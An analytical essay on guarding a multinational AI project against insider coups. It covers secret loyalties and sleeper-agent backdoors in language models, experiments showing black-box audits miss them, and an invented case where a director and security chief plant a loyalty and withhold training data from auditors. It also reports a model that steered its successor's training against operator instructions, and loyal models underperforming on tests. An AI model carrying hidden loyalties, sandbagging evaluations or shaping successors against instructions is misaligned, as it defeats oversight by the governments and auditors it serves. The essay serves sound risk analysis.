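# Guarding an internationally controlled AI project against insider collusion and misuse by its operators

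## What an international AI project would be, and who could misuse it

An international AI project is a body that develops the most advanced AI, with funding and oversight from the governments of several countries. None exists as of early December 2026, though researchers and politicians have been proposing versions of it for some years. Some want countries to share the cost of a technology that most could not afford alone. Others want to end a race in which every competitor has a reason to skimp on safety. The more ambitious plans aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can, and more cheaply.

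*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible international AI bodies into four types: a commission that establishes what experts agree on, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a joint programme of safety research, and a collaborative that develops cutting-edge AI and distributes it. Only the collaborative comes close to the project discussed here. Its operators could misuse the AI they develop, whereas corrupt officials at a standards body could do harm but would not have the AI.

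Designers of an international AI project usually start from older institutions. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory that European governments founded and fund together. Intelsat set up and owned the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from Forethought, an organisation that researches how the arrival of very advanced AI might go, recommends following its pattern. In 1946 American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would have held the most dangerous nuclear materials and plants, but governments never created it. None of the three is a close fit. The people running an AGI project might conceivably be able to use it to take over a country, which CERN's staff could not do with a particle accelerator.

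### What it takes to control an AI

Control of an advanced AI system comes down to control of its weights, its compute and its specification.

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the AI. Compute is this hardware, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The model specification is a document describing how the AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow, and developers train the model to conform to it.

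The model's weights, the chips and the specification depend on one another. A thief can do little with stolen weights without chips, and someone who has only the chips must train a model from scratch. The specification is the weakest of the three, because anyone with both the weights and the chips can retrain the model to follow a different one. A specification that forbids the AI to help with a coup therefore protects the member governments only as long as plotters cannot get both the weights and the chips.

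An international project would probably divide control among several parties. Engineers would handle the weights. A host state would have the data centres on its territory, with police and soldiers nearby, and could cut the power. A governing board would approve the specification, and the governments that founded the project are its founding members, some of which may have special decision rights on the board. An operator is anyone with practical control over the AI systems, whether a director, a senior engineer, a contractor or the host state. A rogue operator is one who uses the AI outside the project's mandate to gain or keep power.

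### How the first AGI project could become a world government

*AGI and World Government*, a short research note from Forethought (January 2026), gives the most direct argument for expecting so much power to collect in one organisation.

Forethought's analysis assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can get an AI to follow the specification they write. Somebody must then decide what the specification says. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is to let the project's governing board decide what the AI should do where the specification is unclear, and to let it change the specification. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI builds.

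An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI so well that progress becomes much faster. The project soon moves from AGI to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and for a while no one else has it. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or sabotage everyone else's attempts to catch up. It acknowledges that this list is speculative. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else is called a decisive strategic advantage.

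The last step is that nobody intervenes in time. Other states would have to notice what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out before the gap grew too wide. If they fail, the project becomes a world government in effect, even though no treaty created one and its founders may not have wanted one. It could still choose to give power back, for example by publishing the weights.

Each step can fail. The first requires an AI that follows its specification and a board that has final authority, but a handful of engineers can hold that authority in practice even when the board has it on paper. Forethought's argument treats the project as a single actor, which is reasonable for its purpose, but a project made up of many governments and thousands of employees is not a single actor.

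The second step depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders during that time. A project that must keep buying chips from a foreign manufacturer throughout the explosion remains exposed to pressure from that manufacturer's government. Forethought says that nobody yet knows the answer to any of these questions, and that the evidence does not rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion. That possibility is enough to justify precautions, although it falls well short of a forecast that such an explosion will happen.

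Whether rivals respond in time depends on who owns the project. A private company that misused its project would be the most likely to be stopped, since its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over. No higher authority can do this to a project led by one government, though other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that chip production needs, until it shared the weights. These threats are weaker against a coalition, which has more military power, may contain the entire semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer adversaries outside to make threats. Forethought favours bringing in more governments to guard against dictatorship, but this also removes some of the outside pressure that could stop the project if that safeguard failed. Much of the disagreement about international projects is over how to weigh these two effects.

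Forethought's note is work in progress, and its author does not currently plan to continue this line of research. It acknowledges that things could go other ways. Bottlenecks could slow everything down and competitors catch up, a misaligned AI could take over, or the world could coordinate sensibly. The note recommends that a coalition of democratic governments, not a company, run the project under interim rules that expire on a set date. Forethought holds these views weakly. It claims only that the prospect of world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, and leaves open whether they are desirable overall.

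### Four dangers

"Misuse of the project" covers several different events, which writers on the subject often treat as one. They need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, if the host state's police may enter the data centre at any time, dishonest staff have more reason to fear being caught, but the other member states have more reason to fear misuse by the host state.

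**One member state seizes the project.** The obvious candidates are the host state and any founding member whose nationals fill the senior posts. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the gain from an international project to its monopoly on developing AGI and to limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. With several governments in control, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian, but their opposition has little effect unless they have some control over the weights or the compute. Forethought's own plan, called "Intelsat for AGI" in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), gives other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaves daily operations to the United States. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it also gives practical control to the country that could most easily seize the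 project.

A member country could also take over by voting. After AGI, it might increase its population very quickly by creating digital citizens or having robots raise children, and under one-person-one-vote it would gain control of the board. Forethought therefore suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, but concedes that shares that match population at the start could become badly disproportionate later.

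**Insiders collude against all the members.** Every government may be keeping to the treaty while people inside the project who were supposed to check one another, such as the director, the head of security and the auditors, break it together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 paper, lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies for which such a project should have detailed response plans, alongside theft of the weights and threats of military action. Forethought describes the same danger in a private company, where the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once AGI existed. The danger doesn't depend on the company being private. Adding member states helps less against this than against a seizure by one state, because plotters can come from several countries as easily as from one.

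**The coalition dominates everyone else.** This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The board votes for it, the staff carry out the vote, and an auditor finds that they followed the mandate. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a body in which all countries govern. One reason is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Another is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. The first reason is a fair argument against autocracy, but it is a poor guide to how a coalition would treat outsiders, because it counts only how many people are represented and leaves out what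 they might vote to do to the rest.

Forethought warns that states outside the coalition may steal the model weights, take short-cuts on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres if they expect to be dominated. It recommends giving these states large benefits and credible reassurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Such reassurances are hard to make credible because the coalition would have to keep its promise even after other states had lost the ability to punish it.

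**The AI escapes everyone's control.** In this case no person is misusing the AI, and most work on the problem is technical alignment research. It is relevant here where it affects the other three. An AI that reliably obeys its operators is less likely to escape control, but it is also more useful to a rogue operator, so progress on alignment does not by itself make the project safe from its own staff. If the project uses AI systems to monitor its employees, that safeguard is only as reliable as those systems.

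### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The nearest thing to an international AI project is a small European effort. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that a serious version would need €30–35 billion over three years, one central hub for researchers and up to five compute hubs.

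Separate initiatives followed. The Commission announced RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argued that a bold enough RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. The initiative that the Commission has since launched under that name is more modest. Companies and foundations, including Nvidia and Google DeepMind, pledge models, computing capacity and funding to scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. In July 2026, the EU also invited bids for seven large AI data centres, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported.

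On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched a joint non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion in resources, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chip maker AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work), equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. By comparison, Juijn and colleagues had already described a single American cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024.

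Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models. The founders emphasize long-term research beyond today's language models, and AGI is not among their stated aims. EFAI's division of control is still worth watching. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that a consortium of states will pool the public compute and own shares in the laboratory, while the laboratory will hire the researchers, pick the projects and allocate the computing time. The founders have not yet settled the terms on which others may use its models or their weights. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

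The United States and China are discussing something much looser. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists its purposes as exchanging methods for testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and running a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also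 announced "joint guardrails", but there were no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

None of this amounts to joint development, and the two countries are moving apart on hardware. The United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips the week of the summit. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he holds to that, any project that relies on those companies will have most of its compute in a single host state.

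Other proposals would slow AI development, and only some of them involve a joint project. Forethought's series includes a proposal for an international convention that would take effect when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. Under another proposal, an international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and let other development continue. Forethought doubts whether the convention could be enforced and is unsure whether anyone can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

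## How a few insiders could turn the project's AI to their own use

### Why seizing power has needed many helpers

Every ruler has needed soldiers to obey orders, civil servants to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. Even a dictator falls if enough of them refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI removed this dependence. They write about coups inside a single country, and parts of their argument change when several governments own the AI.

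A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to describe a military coup as a struggle over expectations. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot their colleagues, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them. Sometimes they call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

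The plotters still have to recruit that tenth, and afterwards they need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back.

AI could remove both needs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI that outperforms human experts, assuming each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. The copies would work day and night, and a developer could train all of them to serve the same person. Robots might replace soldiers and manual workers in the same way. Davidson suggested that 10% of a country's military AI would be enough for plotters if it secretly served them and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

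Insiders who want to misuse an international project's AI need help from some of the researchers who train the models, the engineers who handle the weights, the guards and the auditors. If there are 2,000 of these staff, the plotters must recruit dozens and hide the plot from the rest, any of whom might talk to a journalist or to their own government. As AI takes over these jobs, fewer people have to agree or look away, and eventually two or three might be enough.

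### AI staff that obey the project's leaders

The simplest route is for leaders to replace their employees with AI systems that openly take orders from them, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. In one of its examples, an AI project replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that will follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue that this would slow the work. The system will then obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids it.

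Forethought gives several reasons why leaders might get AI systems that obey them. Leaders have a legitimate claim to obedience, and they want obedient systems for ordinary reasons long before they think of seizing power. It is also hard to write down what an AI should do when laws, instructions and ethics conflict. In a war or other emergency, people will scrutinise these choices less.

Within one country, developers can at least train the AI to follow the law, and courts can settle what the law means. An international project has a founding treaty, staff rules, the law of the host state and the laws of the other members, but no single constitution. Suppose the director orders the AI researchers to hide a new model from three member governments because their agencies leak. The treaty gives every member access but makes an exception for security emergencies. The AI has no supreme court to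 consult on whether the order is legal, and the director's interpretation may be the only one it receives. There may also be no police force to intervene, since treaties that set up international organisations often give them immunity from local courts.

The director of an international project has much less authority than a president. A president can claim that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks a head of state could complete most of a coup openly. The director is an employee whom the member governments can dismiss. Those governments would probably object to AI staff that openly served one person, so a director who wanted such staff would have more reason than a president to hide the AIs' loyalty.

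### Hidden loyalties that pass from one model to the next

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, who say a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and has not disclosed this. A secret loyalty can be narrow, so that a fixed trigger produces one fixed action, or broad, so that the model judges when and how to help. Plotters would get more from a broad one, since they can't foresee every situation in which they'll want help.

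At present, giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects automation to change this. A leader with a staff of obedient AI researchers could have them do the work, then order each generation of models to build the same loyalty into the next. Eventually these models would design or run systems for ministries and armies. A careful inspection at purchase could come too late, because the models would already have had the loyalty for several generations and could try hard to pass. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson says the serious danger begins when AI matches human experts in AI research.

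When several developers compete, a government that distrusts one company's model can ask another company to examine it. Forethought warns that a single national project would remove this option, because nobody outside it would understand the latest techniques for creating or detecting hidden loyalties. The project could audit itself, but its auditing AI might have the same hidden loyalty. An international project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would have the same problem. Each member government could send its own auditors, but if they all used the same outdated tools, they would probably all miss the same hidden loyalty.

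An international project also puts more governments at risk than a national one. If all the members run their ministries and armed forces on the project's models, a single hidden loyalty in those models could affect every member government at once.

### Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities

A small group could also gain power by having far better AI than anyone else, particularly for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading projects. It also expects managers within each project to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to fewer people, usually for sound security reasons, though senior leaders may insist on exempting themselves. Human researchers will no longer need access to the best models once AI does their work for them.

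Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and in an intelligence explosion outsiders might not know how far behind they had fallen. Leaders could keep quiet about a new model, or instruct a model secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests.

Forethought describes plotters using exclusive access to the AI to hack a country's autonomous weapons, or to build an army in automated factories before anyone notices. The factory scenario depends on more speculative claims about what superintelligence could do. On AXRP, Davidson was less sure that access alone would be enough for a head of state. He thought the obvious use would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into important positions.

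An international project with a monopoly would have no rivals by design, so the risk of misuse depends on who has access within it. A board of government representatives might meet only a few times a year. Between meetings, contractors would manage the list of authorised users, the logs of their activity and the records of the project's compute use, so most of what the board knew would come from the contractors.

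Distrust between the member governments could make a plot harder or easier. Governments that are suspicious of one another have reason to watch each other's nationals, and intelligence services to do it, so a plotter faces more potential informers than in a private company. But governments that fear one another's spies may also agree to restrict the best models to a handful of people with security clearances, which would give those few people the exclusive access that a plot requires.

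### How each route opens the others

If AI systems do the project's research and obey its leader, the leader can have them build a secret loyalty into a model without any human accomplices. Exclusive access to the best models helps the leader hide that loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. The model can then work hard for the leader and less hard for everyone else, so the leader may have exclusive access to its full abilities in practice, even where the rules promise equal access. The model could also give the leader's opponents bad advice.

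Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American effort, Project Prometheus, which starts in 2030. Its head replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and on his AI's advice, he has all later systems made secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head orders combat robots to surround the White House.

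Forethought thinks that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came along. If that is right, screening staff for bad intentions will miss some of the most dangerous people, because they don't have those intentions yet.

### A worked case: the director and the security chief

Suppose five governments own an AI project with 600 human researchers. A contractor runs its data centres and employs the security chief. This scenario is invented, though its outline resembles Project Prometheus.

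In the first year, AI systems become faster and cheaper than people at research. The director proposes cutting the human staff to 40, and the board agrees because a state outside the project is catching up. The specification requires the AI systems doing the research to follow the director's lawful instructions. Nobody has done anything wrong so far. A board member who read the specification closely could notice that the director needs no one else's consent, even to change how future models are trained.

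That winter, someone tries to steal the model weights. The security chief recommends limiting the strongest model to 12 people and having his own team review what they do with it. The board, alarmed by the attempt, approves both measures. An auditor could notice that the same man now both grants access and investigates its misuse.

Then the largest founding member starts pressing to use the model for its armed forces. The director fears that this member will take over the project, and he asks the model how to prevent it. One of its suggestions is to train the next model to protect his authority, whatever the board decides. He can order the work himself, but he needs someone to keep the training run out of the records. Insider collusion begins when he approaches the security chief, who shares his fear and also wants the contractor to keep its contract. The security chief could refuse and report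 the director to the board. Failing that, an engineer who compared the electricity bills with the declared training runs might find power use that those runs don't explain.

The five governments send auditors to test the new model. The security chief lets them query it but denies them access to its training data, citing the attempted theft. The auditors find nothing wrong. They could treat the restriction itself as a warning, especially if the treaty entitles them to more access, but each team hears that the other four have accepted the restriction.

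Over the following year, the new model trains its successor, which writes software for the members' ministries and armed forces. The 40 remaining researchers mostly read summaries that AI systems have written. The last good chances to discover the plot before it succeeds depend on luck. One of the researchers might come across training data that nobody can explain, or a defence contractor in a member country might find a suspicious flaw while reviewing the software.

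The board votes to dismiss the director, and the project's systems stop accepting the board's instructions. The director tells each government that the other four have agreed to let him stay on as head of an interim administration. Each government can see that something is wrong but has to find out quickly what the others will do, partly through communication systems that the project's AI helped to build. Like the colonel who has captured the radio station, the director can influence what each government expects the others to do.

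The plot is easiest to stop in the first year, when the only thing anyone could object to is that powers are badly divided. Once a crime has been committed, few people are in a position to discover it. The plot also depends on the project having a monopoly, the AI's loyalty to the director carrying over to the next model, and five armed forces adopting software that they can't fully check. Without these conditions, he might be caught or have too little power to resist dismissal.

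### What experiments have shown about hidden objectives

For several years, researchers have planted hidden objectives in models to test whether anyone can detect or remove them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. According to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), that work showed that the hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that training against it can conceal the behaviour instead of removing it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and others try to find them. Methods that examine a model's internals could uncover the objectives, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

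Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to secretly favour one politician, whereas the hidden objectives in the studies above did not serve any particular person. They describe these as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants.

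The loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 new test conversations that met the condition, regardless of model size. It appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician, and in at most about 1 in 40 where the user did not hold such views.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with black-box methods, in which an auditor can talk to the model but can't look inside it. They gave the auditors different amounts of information and made 30 attempts with each of five techniques on each model. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and telling them which condition activated it didn't help. When they knew the politician's name, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, depending on the technique and model.

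An automated auditing agent did little better. It brought out the behaviour clearly only when it was given both the politician and the condition. The test was then hard to interpret, because even the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of runs.

The training data was more revealing. In further experiments, Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a much larger set of ordinary conversations. With only about 3% harmful examples, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the test conversations, and auditors who knew the politician's name almost never found it. But when an AI monitor read samples of the data with 12.5% harmful examples, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were harmful. At about 3%, one of three was. These are small numbers, though a single correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation. In the worked case, the security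 chief keeps the training data from the auditors.

The loyalty was also limited and somewhat fragile. It made a small model encourage a user to do something, which is far less than planning a seizure of power. Installing it took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a simple trigger with a fixed response worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, so broader loyalties may be even harder to install. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods for examining the model's internals, and these may work better. They also warn that an attacker might disguise the training data well enough to fool a monitor.

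In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is some evidence that a widely used model can come to favour one person, though it doesn't establish that anyone planned this behaviour or tried to conceal it.

A plotter also needs the loyalty to pass to later models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model influence over how its successor was built. When the successor could carry on what the model had learned to regard as itself, the model made it do so about half the time, against the operator's instructions. Most of the time, it also trained the successor to have the same conception of itself. The experiment involved no human principal,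 so it doesn't demonstrate inherited loyalty, but it does suggest that a model with a say in its successor's training may pass on traits its operators didn't ask for. This is also a problem for the plotters, since such a model might disregard their instructions too.

### Objections, and how likely Davidson thinks a coup is

An AI's refusal to help insiders is only a partial safeguard. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties, but says that many suspicious requests have innocent explanations, since researchers who study secret loyalties have to create some. Refusal also works better against an employee who can only use the model than against a director who can have it retrained.

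Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that leaders wouldn't trust a secretly loyal AI, because if it can deceive everyone else for them, it might be deceiving them too. He doubted that the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life to lose, would accept even a one-in-twenty chance of helping the AI itself take over. Davidson was not convinced. He said the company could check the model's loyalty with tests it kept secret from the model. He also expects planted loyalties to become possible before models can develop and hide goals of their own, because planting one could draw on the work of a million AI researchers, while a scheming model would have to work out by itself how to pass every test. But he conceded that plotters would want to spread their AI through the armed forces quickly, and that leaders who seriously feared losing control of it would hesitate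 to do so.

Davidson himself raised other obstacles. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover its secret loyalty five years later with a better test. Employees might look through the training records. Armed forces would run hundreds of different AI systems, and it could be very hard to design them so that one small group secretly controlled them all, particularly with military reviewers looking for foreign sabotage. He thought the plotters might be unable to solve this last problem. These are strong objections to the idea that a company could stage a coup, and they also apply to an international project, where the plotters would have to get their software past the reviewers of several armed forces.

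Davidson thought governments might introduce effective checks before secret loyalties became practical. Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson replied that they might not have AI of similar quality, and that even if they did, they couldn't install it in robots or government offices that the plotters controlled.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said about 10%, which was roughly his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. He called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work, and gave each of these two steps about 40%. The two multiply to 16%, which the other steps would lower somewhat.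 He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to an international project. Davidson combined the risks from private companies and from a president, and the director of such a project would have neither a company nor an army. If the project had a monopoly, a secret loyalty would be harder to detect than he assumed for the United States, where several developers could still check one another. But plotters would have more people to deceive, because more governments would be involved. The size of these effects depends on the project's design, and no such project exists yet to measure them in.

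## The case for several independent civilian labs

Having more than one project makes such a plot harder. A director who captures one of five equally capable labs still has to deal with the other four. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed a network of this kind in 2023.

### A network to defend against rogue AI

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that regulation will fail somewhere, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies or armies will skimp on safety, and terrorists will ignore the rules altogether. He therefore wants a "Plan B" against what he calls rogue AIs, meaning powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether a person such as a rogue operator gave them those goals or they developed them on their own. Since such an AI might be smarter than any human, he thinks the defenders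 will need AI that is smarter than humans too.

Defensive AI of that kind is itself dangerous, because an operator could seize it or lose control of it. Bengio therefore proposes that labs in several democracies develop it. The labs would be non-profits funded mostly by governments but independent of them. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. They would share results with one another and keep much of the work from the public, but would pass on safe by-products, such as medical advances, to universities and companies.

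An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs, set their governance and safety standards, and perhaps pool computing resources and part of the funding. It would also work with a body representing all countries. Bengio suggests a link to the United Nations, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

Bengio (2023) was more specific about secrecy and membership in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a summary for an American advisory committee. The research would be classified, the labs would work closely with national security agencies, and the members might be the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries already know how to share secrets, but they are all rich and closely allied, so limiting membership to them fits poorly with the aim of spreading power around the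 world.

The network differs somewhat from the usual international AI project because its job is defence rather than supplying the world with AGI. But its AI would have to match anything a rogue could use, so its operators would have much the same opportunities for misuse.

### Why Bengio rejects control by a company or a single state

A company's investors expect its revenue to grow, so it competes for market share and keeps important discoveries to itself. If one of those discoveries puts it far ahead, no other lab can restrain it. Bengio adds that commercial pressure favours riskier products, because AI that can act on its own is less safe but has far more commercial uses than AI that can't.

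Governments may be tempted to use the AI for their armies, for economic advantage over other countries, or against political opponents at home. Bengio worries about even a well-behaved democracy having sole control of the most advanced AI, because a political crisis in that country could then endanger everyone.

He also expects authoritarian governments to make worse decisions about dangerous AI. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the one explanation that fits the data best and ignores the others. He thinks democratic decisions are more like Bayesian methods, which weigh every plausible explanation. But parliaments and voters can also settle on a single mistaken view, so the comparison supports involving several democracies more than it supports trusting any one of them.

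### How several labs could contain one

Bengio doesn't set out his central argument formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The labs share their advances with one another.
2. Labs that share their advances have AI of comparable capability.
3. If one lab or its country goes rogue, most of the others don't, and they are willing to act against it.
4. Several labs with comparable AI can contain one rogue.
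5. So no single failure is fatal.

Non-profit labs have no commercial reason to hide discoveries, so sharing is more plausible among them than among companies. It is much less certain that sharing would keep them equally capable during an intelligence explosion. The case for several labs also assumes that the others would act if one went rogue. If that lab is in a powerful allied country, other governments may prefer to wait, especially if their only evidence is a rival lab's word.

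A balance between labs is a better defence against a rogue operator who wants to seize power than against one who wants to destroy, for example with an engineered virus. An operator who wants to rule has to take over institutions and keep them while four equally capable labs look for hidden loyalties, repair hacked systems and warn other governments. Someone who only wants to destroy may need to succeed only once. Bengio's later paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" as a category of catastrophic risk. If weak actors can cause a catastrophe, having equally strong opponents won't necessarily prevent one.

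### One lab against five

Suppose each lab has a 2% chance of going rogue over some period, through its operators, its host state or its AI, and that the labs fail independently. The 2% is invented to make the argument easier to follow.

With a single lab, the chance of a rogue is 2%. With five, the chance that none goes rogue is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. The chance that a majority goes rogue is the chance of exactly three, plus exactly four, plus all five:

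10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0078%

That is about 1 in 13,000. (The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to pick three labs, or four, out of five.)

If each lab independently has a 2% chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one of five does is 9.6%. Five labs are therefore nearly five times as dangerous as one if a single rogue lab is enough for catastrophe. If catastrophe requires a majority of the five to go rogue, the risk is about 250 times lower than with one lab. Between these extremes, the remaining labs can contain a rogue some of the time. Five labs are then safer than one only if containment fails in fewer than about 21% of the cases in which any lab goes rogue, since 21% of 9.6% is about 2%, the risk from a single lab.

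| Number of labs | At least one goes rogue | A majority goes rogue | How often containment must succeed to beat a single lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | – |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.12% | 66% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% | 79% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.000001% | 89% |

Adding labs makes a rogue majority very unlikely, but it also means more rogue labs to contain. Going from five labs to ten removes a risk that was already tiny and nearly doubles how often containment has to work.

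The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the labs fail independently, because they share their work. If one lab passes on training data that contains a secret loyalty, or a safety method with an unnoticed flaw, all five may fail together. If 0.5 percentage points of each lab's 2% risk came from a cause that affects every lab at once, the chance of a rogue majority would be about 0.5%. That is more than 60 times the earlier figure, but still a quarter of the risk from a single lab.

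This is a problem for the proposal, because the sharing that keeps the labs equal also makes them more likely to fail together. Bengio wants the labs to pursue different approaches independently and then share what they learn, mainly because he thinks science advances faster that way. If the labs exchanged findings but trained their own models on their own data, the models would also share fewer flaws, though this would mean paying for five full training runs. Separate training wouldn't prevent failures that have a shared political cause. In a major war, for example, five allied governments might all demand military use of their labs in the same week.

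### What Bengio has changed since 2023

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) widens the question to what sort of multilateral organisation should develop AGI and superintelligence themselves, not only defences against them. He favours bodies that governments fund but keep at arm's length, such as CERN. He now presents a network of labs as an additional step that could "further decentralize power". He also raises the possibility of a self-coup, in which people already in office use superintelligence to take power they aren't entitled to.

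In the 2024 paper, Bengio allows governments a larger role. One option he considers is a partnership between governments and companies in which most frontier work happens under a secured government umbrella, with safe commercial spin-offs. That would protect the weights better than leaving them with private companies, but it is hard to reconcile with labs independent of any government. Bengio also says no reliable way yet exists to verify compliance with an AI treaty, and hopes mechanisms built into chips could provide one.

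In his December 2025 essay, he warns of concentration of power among strong actors, chaos from weak ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that because all three risks are global, the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good. That aim is broader than a defensive coalition of democracies, and it gives countries outside the coalition a stronger claim to a say.

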